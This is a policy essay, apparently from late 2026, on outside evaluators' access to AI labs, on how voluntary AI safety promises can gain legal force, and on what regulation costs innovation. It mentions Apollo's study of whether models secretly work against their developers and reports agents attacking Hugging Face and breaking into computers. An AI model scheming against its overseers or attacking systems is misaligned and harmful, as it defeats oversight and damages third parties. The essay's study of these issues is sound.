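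METR is the only evaluator with this much access to Anthropic. Evaluators on a middle tier will see less but can publish without permission. SecureBio, a biosecurity charity, is on the lowest tier. It is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish what it finds.

OpenAI took longer. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave or work internally. Apollo has published the most detail about its terms:

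| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything OpenAI decides the assessment doesn't need |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto it | Two reports |
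| Redactions | Only in narrow categories set in advance; METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable; Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo is looking at whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Outsiders could hardly tell whether models have tried it during internal use without seeing the company's records.

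In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The terms of the agreements support this criticism. OpenAI gives evaluators "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on the assessment, whereas an employee can come across a problem that nobody planned to assess. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House Accord, which are less demanding than Altman's promise. It also calls this a first phase, so it may still widen access.

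Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, a restriction that could hide an important finding. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a test, and there is no written record of it. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers may never learn about the test. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help only if evaluators could also use what they heard.

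Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. A company could easily give written protection to staff who answer an evaluator's questions, and this would make its promise of access more believable.

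Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. The physical access is similar, but a bank cannot choose its examiners, and the examiners' agency can order the bank to change. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, who can only publish their findings and rely on others to act on them.

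## Decide what law must stand behind the promise

Evaluators cannot make an AI company keep a promise. The American government had a similar problem with radio stations in 1926. Most stations kept to the frequencies it assigned until a court ruled that year that it had no power to enforce the assignments. Within months, many stations were drowning each other out.

### Radio in 1926 and 1927

Under the Radio Act of 1912, the Secretary of Commerce licensed stations, but a licence did not give a station sole use of a frequency. From 1922 the secretary, Herbert Hoover, held conferences where broadcasters discussed how to share the airwaves. He then assigned frequencies, and most stations cooperated even though a court had already ruled that he could not refuse a licence.

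In 1925 Hoover let Zenith, a radio manufacturer, broadcast only from ten o'clock to midnight on Thursdays, and only if General Electric's station in Denver didn't want the time. Zenith moved to another frequency without permission, and the government took it to court. In April 1926 the judge ruled that the law did not let Hoover restrict a station's hours or frequency. The Attorney General's office agreed in July, and Hoover stopped trying to impose such limits. Almost 200 new stations went on the air over the next seven months, while existing ones changed frequency and raised their power as they pleased. In February 1927 Congress passed a new Radio Act, creating a commission that could assign frequencies and refuse licences.

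The economist Thomas Hazlett (1987), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, argues that Congress gave the commission more power than the problem required. Somebody had to define which stations could use which frequencies and let those stations sue intruders. But the government did not also have to choose the broadcasters. It could have auctioned the frequencies, for example.

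Courts had already begun to create such rights. In November 1926 an Illinois judge protected the Chicago Tribune's station from a newcomer because the Tribune had used its frequency first. *Oak Leaves and the Origins of the 1927 Radio Act* (Hazlett, 1998) argues that the ruling helped prompt Congress to act. On Hazlett's account, the Act overrode private claims so that established broadcasters and regulators could share the benefits of valuable licences.

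Jackson (2023) disagrees in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, calling it a myth that property rights and markets would have worked better than the 1927 system. The Illinois case is thin evidence that they would have, because it was one local ruling and doesn't show that judges could have resolved disputes among hundreds of stations whose signals crossed state lines. But Hazlett is right that preventing interference did not require officials to judge what stations broadcast. In 1930 the commission took away a Los Angeles preacher's licence partly because it found his attacks on officials and other clergy "sensational rather than instructive".

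Even on Hazlett's account, stations needed a court that could order an intruder off the air. The two sides disagree about which law would have been enough, but both assume that some law was necessary. Radio was also an easy case, because interference hurt the broadcasters themselves and many of them wanted Congress to stop it. AI companies have less reason to ask for a law against harm that falls on other people.

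### How the threat of a law produces promises

A law can affect companies before it passes. In a model published in 1998, the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli describe a company that bargains with a regulator while a stricter law remains possible. If the law would cost the company 100 and has a 40 per cent chance of passing, the company expects to lose 40, so it gains from any promise that ends the threat and costs less than 40. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the company won't make a promise that costs more than 10.

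The regulator is gambling too, since it may end up with neither a law nor a promise. Companies usually start with the cheapest precautions, so a promise that costs them 25 might do as much good as a 40 per cent chance of the full law. Both sides would then prefer any promise costing between 25 and 40 to gambling on the law. A tough regulator would get a promise costing close to 40 and a weak one close to 25, but either promise would do less good than the law itself.

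*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) considers companies that act before anyone starts to bargain. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so companies can discourage it by doing part of what the campaigners want. Suppose a campaign would cost 10 and have a 40 per cent chance of winning a law worth 60 to the campaigners. Their expected gain is 24, so they campaign. If companies voluntarily provide 36 of the 60, the law would add only 24, and a 40 per cent chance of that is worth 9.6, less than the campaign would cost. When people are harder to organize, companies can prevent a campaign with a weaker promise. If campaigning cost 20, for example, they would need to provide only a little over 10.

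Maxwell and his co-authors also found that toxic emissions fell more in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups. This fits the model, though companies in those states may also have had customers who cared more about pollution.

Such a bargain may cause delay. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017), which presents a later model, finds that self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but can postpone public rules. That may be acceptable if the harm is mild and reversible, but it is harder to justify if a single accident could kill thousands of people.

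The threat of legislation facing AI companies has both risen and fallen. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If companies think the president will stop such laws, they have less reason to make demanding promises.

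November's elections made a law more likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Trump can still veto a bill, and Democrats would need Republican votes in both houses to reach the two-thirds majorities required to override him.

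### Whether companies keep promises made under threat

Both bargaining models assume that a company will do what it promises. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) tested this assumption on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of the plants had committed to police themselves by joining a federal programme that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations.

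Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Plants that joined under an explicit threat of punishment were less likely to keep their commitments than those that joined without one. Plants with poor records of obeying the law were also less likely to keep them, although their neighbours had the most to gain from an improvement.

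A threat may therefore persuade a company to make a promise but do little to make the company keep it. The evidence is not conclusive, because plants were not randomly assigned to the programme, and managers who volunteered without a threat may have cared more about compliance from the beginning. The result on surveillance seems more useful to a drafter, since a government can decide how often to inspect. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

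A voluntary promise can also weaken the threat of regulation that produced it. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often ask for environmental laws. They described voluntary programmes by companies and measured how much participants still wanted the government to act. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

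This makes a weak promise more valuable to companies. Suppose again that a law would cost them 100 and has a 40 per cent chance of passing. If a promise that costs 10 cuts that chance to 10 per cent, their total expected cost falls from 40 to 20. The public gets a small improvement but probably won't get the law.

Attitudes measured in an experiment may not last, especially if the companies later have accidents. AI developers made several joint promises between 2023 and 2026, but public concern about AI became strong enough to affect an election. This suggests that a one-page accord cannot reassure people for long if AI agents keep breaking into computers. Concern might have been stronger without the promises, though, so the election doesn't refute the experiments.

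### Ways a promise can acquire legal force

A voluntary promise can matter in court without a new law. The first three routes in the table use existing laws, while the last two need a legislature or regulator to act first.

| Route | Who can use it | Main weakness for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Deception law | Consumer protection agencies, state attorneys general and sometimes customers | A company can avoid it by promising less |
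| Negligence | People whom the company has injured | It works only after the harm |
| Contract | The other party to the contract | Outsiders usually cannot enforce it |
| Incorporation into law or regulation | The agency that enforces the law | The standard can go out of date |
| A code as evidence of compliance | A regulator or court that is judging whether a company met a legal duty | It needs a legal duty to begin with |

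#### Deception

American law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. This standard let it act against TRUSTe for skipping reviews. If an AI company tells customers that it tests every model before release but doesn't, the FTC could bring a similar case.

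News that the FTC was investigating AI companies came on 30 September 2026, a day after the White House Accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). But the inquiry began before the Accord, and the agency took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The agency was expected to look at unfair and deceptive practices, probably including harm from AI systems that escape control.

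The FTC later sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas covering security incidents, safeguards and some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators could use this material to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. When the FTC confirmed its inquiry, it did not say whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

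Deception law gives companies a reason to be vague. If a company says "We test every model for its ability to break into computers", investigators could prove the claim false. It is much safer for the company, but much less useful to everyone else, to say "We believe companies should have robust controls". The law may also not cover a promise about biological weapons if the promise doesn't influence what customers buy. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence. It usually has to obtain an order first, and can then seek fines if the company breaks it.

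The ban on unfair practices applies even if a company has promised nothing, so it is harder to escape. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. This would be easier to show for stolen medical records than for a risk that has not yet hurt anyone.

#### Negligence

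In March 1928 a gale off New Jersey sank coal barges that two tugs were towing up the Atlantic coast. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed the weather reports that might have sent them into port. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held these owners liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new and available device.

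The case, known as *The T.J. Hooper*, shows that following a voluntary standard is evidence that a company took reasonable care, but a court can still decide that the standard was too low. Ignoring a standard that competitors follow makes a company look careless. An AI developer's safety framework could matter in the same way. If the framework said that agents under test would have no internet access, and one of them broke into a hospital's computers over the internet, the hospital's lawyers would quote that promise.

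They would still have to show that the lapse caused the damage, which is difficult if other people acted between the two. If a model gave someone part of the advice needed to make a weapon, for example, the company could argue that the person would have found the advice elsewhere.

Two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would give victims of AI break-ins a clearer right to sue the companies that develop or operate AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

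#### Contracts

Customers can write safety promises into their contracts with AI developers. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises businesses to review those contracts for new safety and reporting obligations. A hospital might require a developer to follow its published framework and report any break-in within 24 hours. If the developer took a week to report one, the hospital could sue for breach of contract without proving negligence.

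But a contract mainly protects the people who sign it. If the same model attacked somebody else, the victim usually could not enforce the hospital's contract. A government that buys AI could demand wider protections because it represents the public, although its influence would depend on how much the developer wanted its business.

#### Incorporation into law

A legislature can also make a private standard compulsory, as 46 states had done with the boiler code that McDonnell & Miller misused. It must then decide what happens when the standard changes. If the law names one edition, it may still require an old test after engineers have replaced it. If the law automatically adopts every future edition, a private committee can change people's legal duties without a vote by the legislature, which some American courts have refused to allow.

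For AI, a legislature could set the lasting duties in statute and let a public agency approve each new edition of the tests. The agency would need enough staff to review what the committee sent before deciding whether to approve it.

#### A code as evidence of compliance

The European Union uses a looser arrangement for frontier models. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and adopt a copyright policy. If a model poses a systemic risk, its developer must also assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes ways to meet these duties. Developers that sign it can use it to show compliance, though it gives them less protection than a harmonized standard would.

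Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, so it has to show that it complies in some other way. A company that refused to sign the White House Accord, by contrast, took on no duty.

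Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

Under the code, each signatory still decides what level of systemic risk it will accept and explains why in its own framework. But it has to give that framework to the Commission's AI Office. The office's staff can ask for more information and question a threshold that looks too generous, which nobody had the power to do under the Seoul commitments.

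### What American states require

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government.

| State | Main requirement for large frontier developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents | January 2026 |
| New York | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Have an independent auditor check compliance every year | Audits from 2028 |

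California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act turns a voluntary framework into something close to a binding one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and follow it, and must not make materially false statements about its compliance. This closes one gap in ordinary deception law, because California does not have to show that a customer relied on the promise when buying something.

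A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could also put its more ambitious promises in a separate document that the law does not cover. California's approach therefore works well against a company that secretly ignores its rules, but much less well against one that openly weakens them.

California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is only 0.005 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year. The European maximum is 3 per cent. The Californian fine would hardly deter a company tempted to rush a model out ahead of a rival, though the company might worry about the publicity or how the violation would look in a later lawsuit.

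Reporting deadlines also differ. California generally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. Short deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident, so they do little to speed up reports of incidents it hasn't noticed. OpenAI, for example, at first failed to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

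Illinois's audits address a different weakness, that a state attorney general may not know what happens inside a company. Their value will depend on who conducts them and what they check. California has passed separate laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). That could give companies in other states a ready-made test of an auditor's competence. Connecticut's narrower law concentrates, according to Tam, on internal reports of risk and whistleblower protection.

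### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI safety. The leading House bill was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report incidents, assess risks continually and submit to independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would extend to models that companies use only internally, which most voluntary promises about release do not cover.

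The hardest argument has been over state laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by the same two members that would have overridden state rules for three years. The version they introduced in July would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would set a minimum and leave more protective state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

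If the federal law required a report within 15 days and a state required one within three, the state could lose its deadline under the July version but keep it under the November version. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and the sponsors would have to introduce a new one.

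*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a broader measure that senators were negotiating. The draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care would require companies to take reasonable precautions even against dangers their promises didn't cover.

Other bills focus on stopping AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public.

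Technology companies want one national rule because complying with fifty could be expensive. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from Matt Schruers, who runs a trade group called the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the information they could use to do it. The group's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption, so the estimate is weak evidence of what compliance costs.

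Conflicting state laws are a real problem, but the frontier safety laws mostly don't conflict. A developer can meet both California's and New York's reporting deadlines by following the shorter one. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggests that Congress match the strongest state protections. If it did, companies would have little reason to object to a federal minimum, because few states would need to go beyond it.

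### Waiting or legislating

The best reason to wait before legislating is that nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work, and a statute is slower to correct than an industry standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposes a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His argument applies equally to a test that Congress writes into a statute and doesn't update.

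Officials may also misuse the powers legislators give them, as the radio commission did with the preacher. An official who can block any model could favour a political ally or punish a company whose chatbot criticized the government. A narrow law about reports and audits carries less of this risk than a general power to license models.

The Trump administration has suggested that existing law may be enough. Trump has said the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies "will rein things in if we have to". According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the White House's AI task force is considering whether existing liability laws could hold companies accountable.

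Lawsuits might be enough to deter ordinary harm, but even with better enforcement they cannot fully deter a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million. The public would benefit if the company spent $500 million on a precaution that removed the risk, but the company would be spending five times what it expected to save. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, if anyone would insure such a risk. Otherwise the government has to require the precaution before the disaster.

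A statute can also bind companies that have promised nothing. This matters most for harms that someone can cause with the least protected model available. American law would still struggle to reach a foreign developer that publishes its weights, but it could cover one that sells its model in the United States. Companies would also find a statutory duty harder to drop than Anthropic found its promise to pause.

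Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want federal legislation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a federal agency in June, and OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September. A federal law that stopped rivals from rushing would help a developer that wants to be careful, but it might also replace a stricter state law.

Critics object to such proposals for opposing reasons. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, suspects that leading companies want rules that keep competitors out. A safety group told Roll Call that the June draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Sanders and Casar would stop advanced development first and decide on the rules later. Drafters can test the first criticism by asking what each duty would cost a small developer. They can test the second by asking whether the proposal would let any official act before a dangerous model caused harm.

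Congress can act before settling which safety tests are best. It could require companies to publish their frameworks, report accidents, admit qualified auditors and protect employees who speak to the auditors. None of these requirements depends on a particular test, and California and Illinois already require parts of this. Inspectors could then monitor companies routinely. In Short and Toffel's study, routine monitoring seemed to make plants keep their commitments.

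An emergency power to stop a model is more dangerous to grant, but without one, officials might be unable to stop a company from continuing with a model that its own auditor considered unsafe. The FRONTIER Act sensibly limits this power to imminent catastrophic risks, though "imminent" could prevent officials from acting on a severe danger that is months away. Congress could let them act earlier if an independent evaluator had confirmed the danger, and make each order lapse after, say, 14 days unless a judge renewed it.

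## Measure the effect on innovation and growth

Laws that make AI companies publish frameworks and give auditors access will cost those companies money. Opponents may blame the laws if the industry slows down, and supporters may cite continued growth as proof that the laws did no harm. Testing either claim requires an estimate of how the industry would have done without the laws.

The best estimates usually come from studies with a comparison group, as when Gross compared Southern railways with steamships. The choice of measure also matters, because sales, investment and new products don't always rise and fall together.

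### Crediting standards with part of national growth

Standards bodies like to cite studies of whole economies. DIN, the German national standards body, commissioned one in 2000 that put the benefit of standards to Germany at about €16 billion a year. According to DIN, a second study in 2011 put it at €16.77 billion. *The Economic Contribution of Standards to the UK Economy* (Hogan, Sheehy and Jayasuriya, 2015), written for the British Standards Institution (BSI), credited standards with 37.4 per cent of the growth in British labour productivity between 1921 and 2013.

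Such studies use a *production function*, an equation that relates a country's output to what goes into producing it. A simple version is:

Y = A × Kᵃ × Lᵇ × Sᶜ

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and S is the stock of standards. A covers everything else that affects productivity. The exponent c is the *elasticity* of output with respect to standards, roughly the percentage by which output rises when the stock of standards grows by 1 per cent and nothing else changes.

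Researchers measure S by counting the standards in the national catalogue, adding new ones and subtracting withdrawn ones. They then find the exponents that best fit several decades of data. The German researchers also included patents and payments for foreign technology, so that the effects of these would not be attributed to standards.

Suppose the elasticity is 0.1 and the catalogue of standards grows by 5 per cent a year. Standards then account for 0.1 × 5, or half a percentage point, of annual growth. If the economy grew by 2 per cent that year, standards would account for a quarter of its growth. With an elasticity of 0.05, about what researchers estimated for Britain from 1948 to 2002, the share would be an eighth.

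Hogan and colleagues attribute £8.2 billion of Britain's £29.0 billion of economic growth in 2013 to standards, but their estimate depends on the assumption that standards contributed about the same share of growth every year since 1921.

### Why growth may produce standards

Growth also gives committees more to standardize. The spread of electric light raised output and led engineers to write wiring codes. An economist estimating a production function might mistakenly attribute the growth from electric light to the codes.

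Suppose, as an extreme case, that standards have no effect on growth. New technology makes an economy grow by 2 per cent a year, and committees respond by adding 4 per cent a year to the catalogue of standards. A researcher who compared only those two figures would estimate the elasticity of output with respect to standards at 0.5, when the true figure is zero.

Researchers have found that British productivity and the BSI catalogue of standards kept a stable relationship over several decades. That makes a coincidence less likely, but the relationship would be just as stable if growth produced the standards. *Standards, Learning and Growth in Britain 1901-2009* treats the catalogue as a store of knowledge whose growth "reflected underlying aggregate technological advance", and says its own estimate should be interpreted with caution.

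Menon Economics compared 19 European countries and still found a positive relationship between standards and productivity after allowing for labour, capital, patents and lasting differences between countries. This rules out some other explanations, but a burst of new technology could have both raised productivity and led committees to write more standards.

Counting standards is also crude, since a standard for the internet's basic protocol counts the same as one for a type of screw. Hogan and colleagues warn that standards work together with education and new technology, so it is hard to separate their effects.

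They also surveyed 527 British companies, of which 48 per cent reported a net benefit from standards and 36 per cent reported higher productivity. Managers probably know what they spend on following a standard, but they have to guess how their company would have done without it.

Even a perfect national estimate would be an average over thousands of standards, so a drafter could not use it to judge whether one more, such as a test for AI models, would help or hurt.

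### Where studies of innovation agree and conflict

Knut Blind, Martin Kenney, Aija Leiponen and Timothy Simcoe introduced ten papers on the subject in *Standards and innovation* (2023), a review in Research Policy. They note that standards often define how products connect, which features are critical for safety, and even how people measure innovation. Standards for measurement can mislead researchers. If a standard specifies which test AI developers should report, scores may rise because developers train for that test, even if their models are no more useful.

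Researchers broadly agree that standards help a technology spread and support small improvements to it. They disagree more about radical innovation, because a standard can give inventors a common base to build on or discourage them from trying a different design. The effect can also depend on the market. In the survey of German firms, formal standards were associated with higher innovation efficiency only in uncertain markets.

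The same standard can also affect different firms in opposite ways. In *Do Technology Standards Induce Innovation in Environmental Technologies When Coordination is Important?* (2023), Gregoire-Zawilski and Popp studied smart grids, which use digital technology to manage electricity networks. They found that standards reduced innovation, mainly among large firms, but brought in more firms that had never innovated in the field. They think the standards gave newcomers useful information. Some of the lost innovation may have been rival designs for the same job, in which case losing it did little harm.

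### European data protection and venture capital

Binding rules are easier to study in one respect, because they have a known start date. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how organizations use personal data, took effect on 25 May 2018. Fines can reach 4 per cent of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares investment in European and American start-ups from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the number of monthly deals for European start-ups fell by 26.1 per cent relative to American ones, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. The drop was about 31 per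 cent for start-ups that relied more on data.

This method is called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose American deals rise from 200 a month to 280, or 40 per cent, while European deals rise from 100 to 105. If European deals would have grown at the American rate without the rule, there would have been 140 of them, so the rule's estimated effect is a fall of 25 per cent. A study can therefore be right that a rule reduced investment even though investment grew. Venture investment in Europe kept growing until 2021.

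The comparison can exaggerate the effect if the rule moves money from one group to the other. Suppose each region has 100 deals and investors move ten of them from Europe to America, leaving Europe with 90 and America with 110. Europe would appear to have lost 18 per cent of its deals, although it lost only 10 per cent and the total did not change. Jia, Jin and Wagman found similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world, which makes this less of a worry.

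American investors seem to have pulled back most. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, estimated that European deals led by Americans fell by 20.63 per cent. For deals by European investors, the estimated fall was 12.98 per cent and not statistically significant. Two of the four economists acknowledged support from the organization Data Catalyst.

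A revised version of the paper, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), adds a comparison between industries that depend heavily on data and those that don't. This helps to remove the effect of anything that affected all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy. In the data-heavy industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 per cent relative to the comparison groups.

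These studies are good evidence that the GDPR discouraged some investment in start-ups, but they do not measure how many useful products Europe lost as a result.

### The apps that disappeared

For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent.

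No comparison group could be found for measuring the GDPR's effect on apps. In the year after it took effect, 42.1 per cent of apps from European Union developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7 and 50 per cent of apps from developers in six non-EU countries. The GDPR may have affected developers everywhere, since many have European users. Something else may also have been removing apps around the world.

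Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google was another cause of the fall in the number of apps in its store. In December 2017 Google announced minimum technical requirements for apps, and it was also removing apps that copied popular ones or broke its privacy rules. The number of apps began to fall sharply in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had been removing outdated apps for years, had no similar fall.

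Janßen and colleagues point out that 29.7 per cent of apps asking for sensitive information disappeared within one quarter, compared with 15.6 per cent of other apps. Apps that disappeared had also received fewer updates. But both patterns would be likely if Google was removing outdated apps and those with poor privacy practices.

Their survey of 650 German developers is better evidence that the GDPR had some effect. One in seven had removed an app because of it, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. This suggests a real loss, though probably a smaller one than the disappearance of a third of all apps.

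Many of the lost apps had little value. Those that disappeared around the time of the GDPR accounted for only about 3.3 per cent of use. The fall in new apps could matter more, because developers can't easily predict which ones will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate that fewer new apps would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32 per cent. Their estimate excludes privacy gains that users do not notice.

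Apple's store had a similar fall in new apps, which weakens the case that Google's clean-up caused the fall. But Apple had also tightened its rules in 2017, when it began rejecting many apps made from commercial templates. The 32 per cent estimate depends on how much of the fall the GDPR caused, and nobody has separated its effect from that of the stores' policies.

In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a review published in February 2026, Martin and von Grafenstein also doubt the app study but conclude that the GDPR has hurt European innovation on balance. One of the more careful studies they cover found no fall in German firms' total innovation up to 2020, but sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9 per cent, while sales of products new only to the firm rose by 1.8 per cent. These effects are small but could add up if they last.

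The GDPR binds every company that handles Europeans' data, so its effects are a poor guide to how large the effects of a voluntary commitment would be. The GDPR studies are more useful as a warning that new companies may suffer most, since they have fewer lawyers and less data of their own.

### AI companies' revenue since 2023

OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects its current sales over a full year, rose from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. During those years the company made the White House and Seoul commitments and published a safety framework.

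So the promises did not prevent OpenAI from growing roughly tenfold. They may still have slowed or helped its growth, and the revenue figures are consistent with either. If OpenAI would have reached $25 billion without the promises, they cost it $5 billion a year in revenue, but if it would have reached only $15 billion, they helped it win customers.

They are also weak evidence about the effects of stricter rules, because many of the promises required only modest changes. Nor can we judge the commitments' effect from a single company's success or failure. Inflection made the same White House commitments in July 2023, and most of its staff had left for Microsoft by March 2024, but that doesn't show that the commitments caused the departures.

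### Costs, delays and smaller developers

AI companies rarely publish how much they spend on keeping their safety promises. Even a researcher with access to their accounts would have to work out how much of that spending the promises caused. If a company spends $50 million on testing and would have spent $40 million anyway, its promises cost it $10 million.

Most official estimates of compliance costs are for AI systems other than frontier models. In 2021 the European Commission forecast that the AI Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4 per cent of its price. The forecast covered products such as hiring software, so it is little help in estimating the cost of testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

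Surveys of companies that use AI differ widely on how many find the GDPR an obstacle. In 2024, 52 per cent of German companies told the digital trade association Bitkom that the GDPR obstructed their use of AI. In a survey by the research institute ZEW, only 24 per cent of firms in Germany's information economy said the regulation hindered or prevented their use of AI. Both shares had risen, but the gap between them shows how much the results depend on whom researchers ask and how they word the question. A study of eleven large American financial companies found that those with more European business had invested more in AI, perhaps because the GDPR had forced them to organize their data. Martin and von Grafenstein doubt that this would apply to ordinary European firms.

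Release dates are easier to observe, but it is still hard to tell why companies chose them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of testing and improvement. That was before any of the joint promises, so a company may delay a model for safety even if it has made no such promise. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had since cut some testers' time from months to days. If so, their testing became shorter after the promises, though competition is a more likely cause than the promises. The pauses of 2026 are no easier to interpret, because most of them followed accidents.

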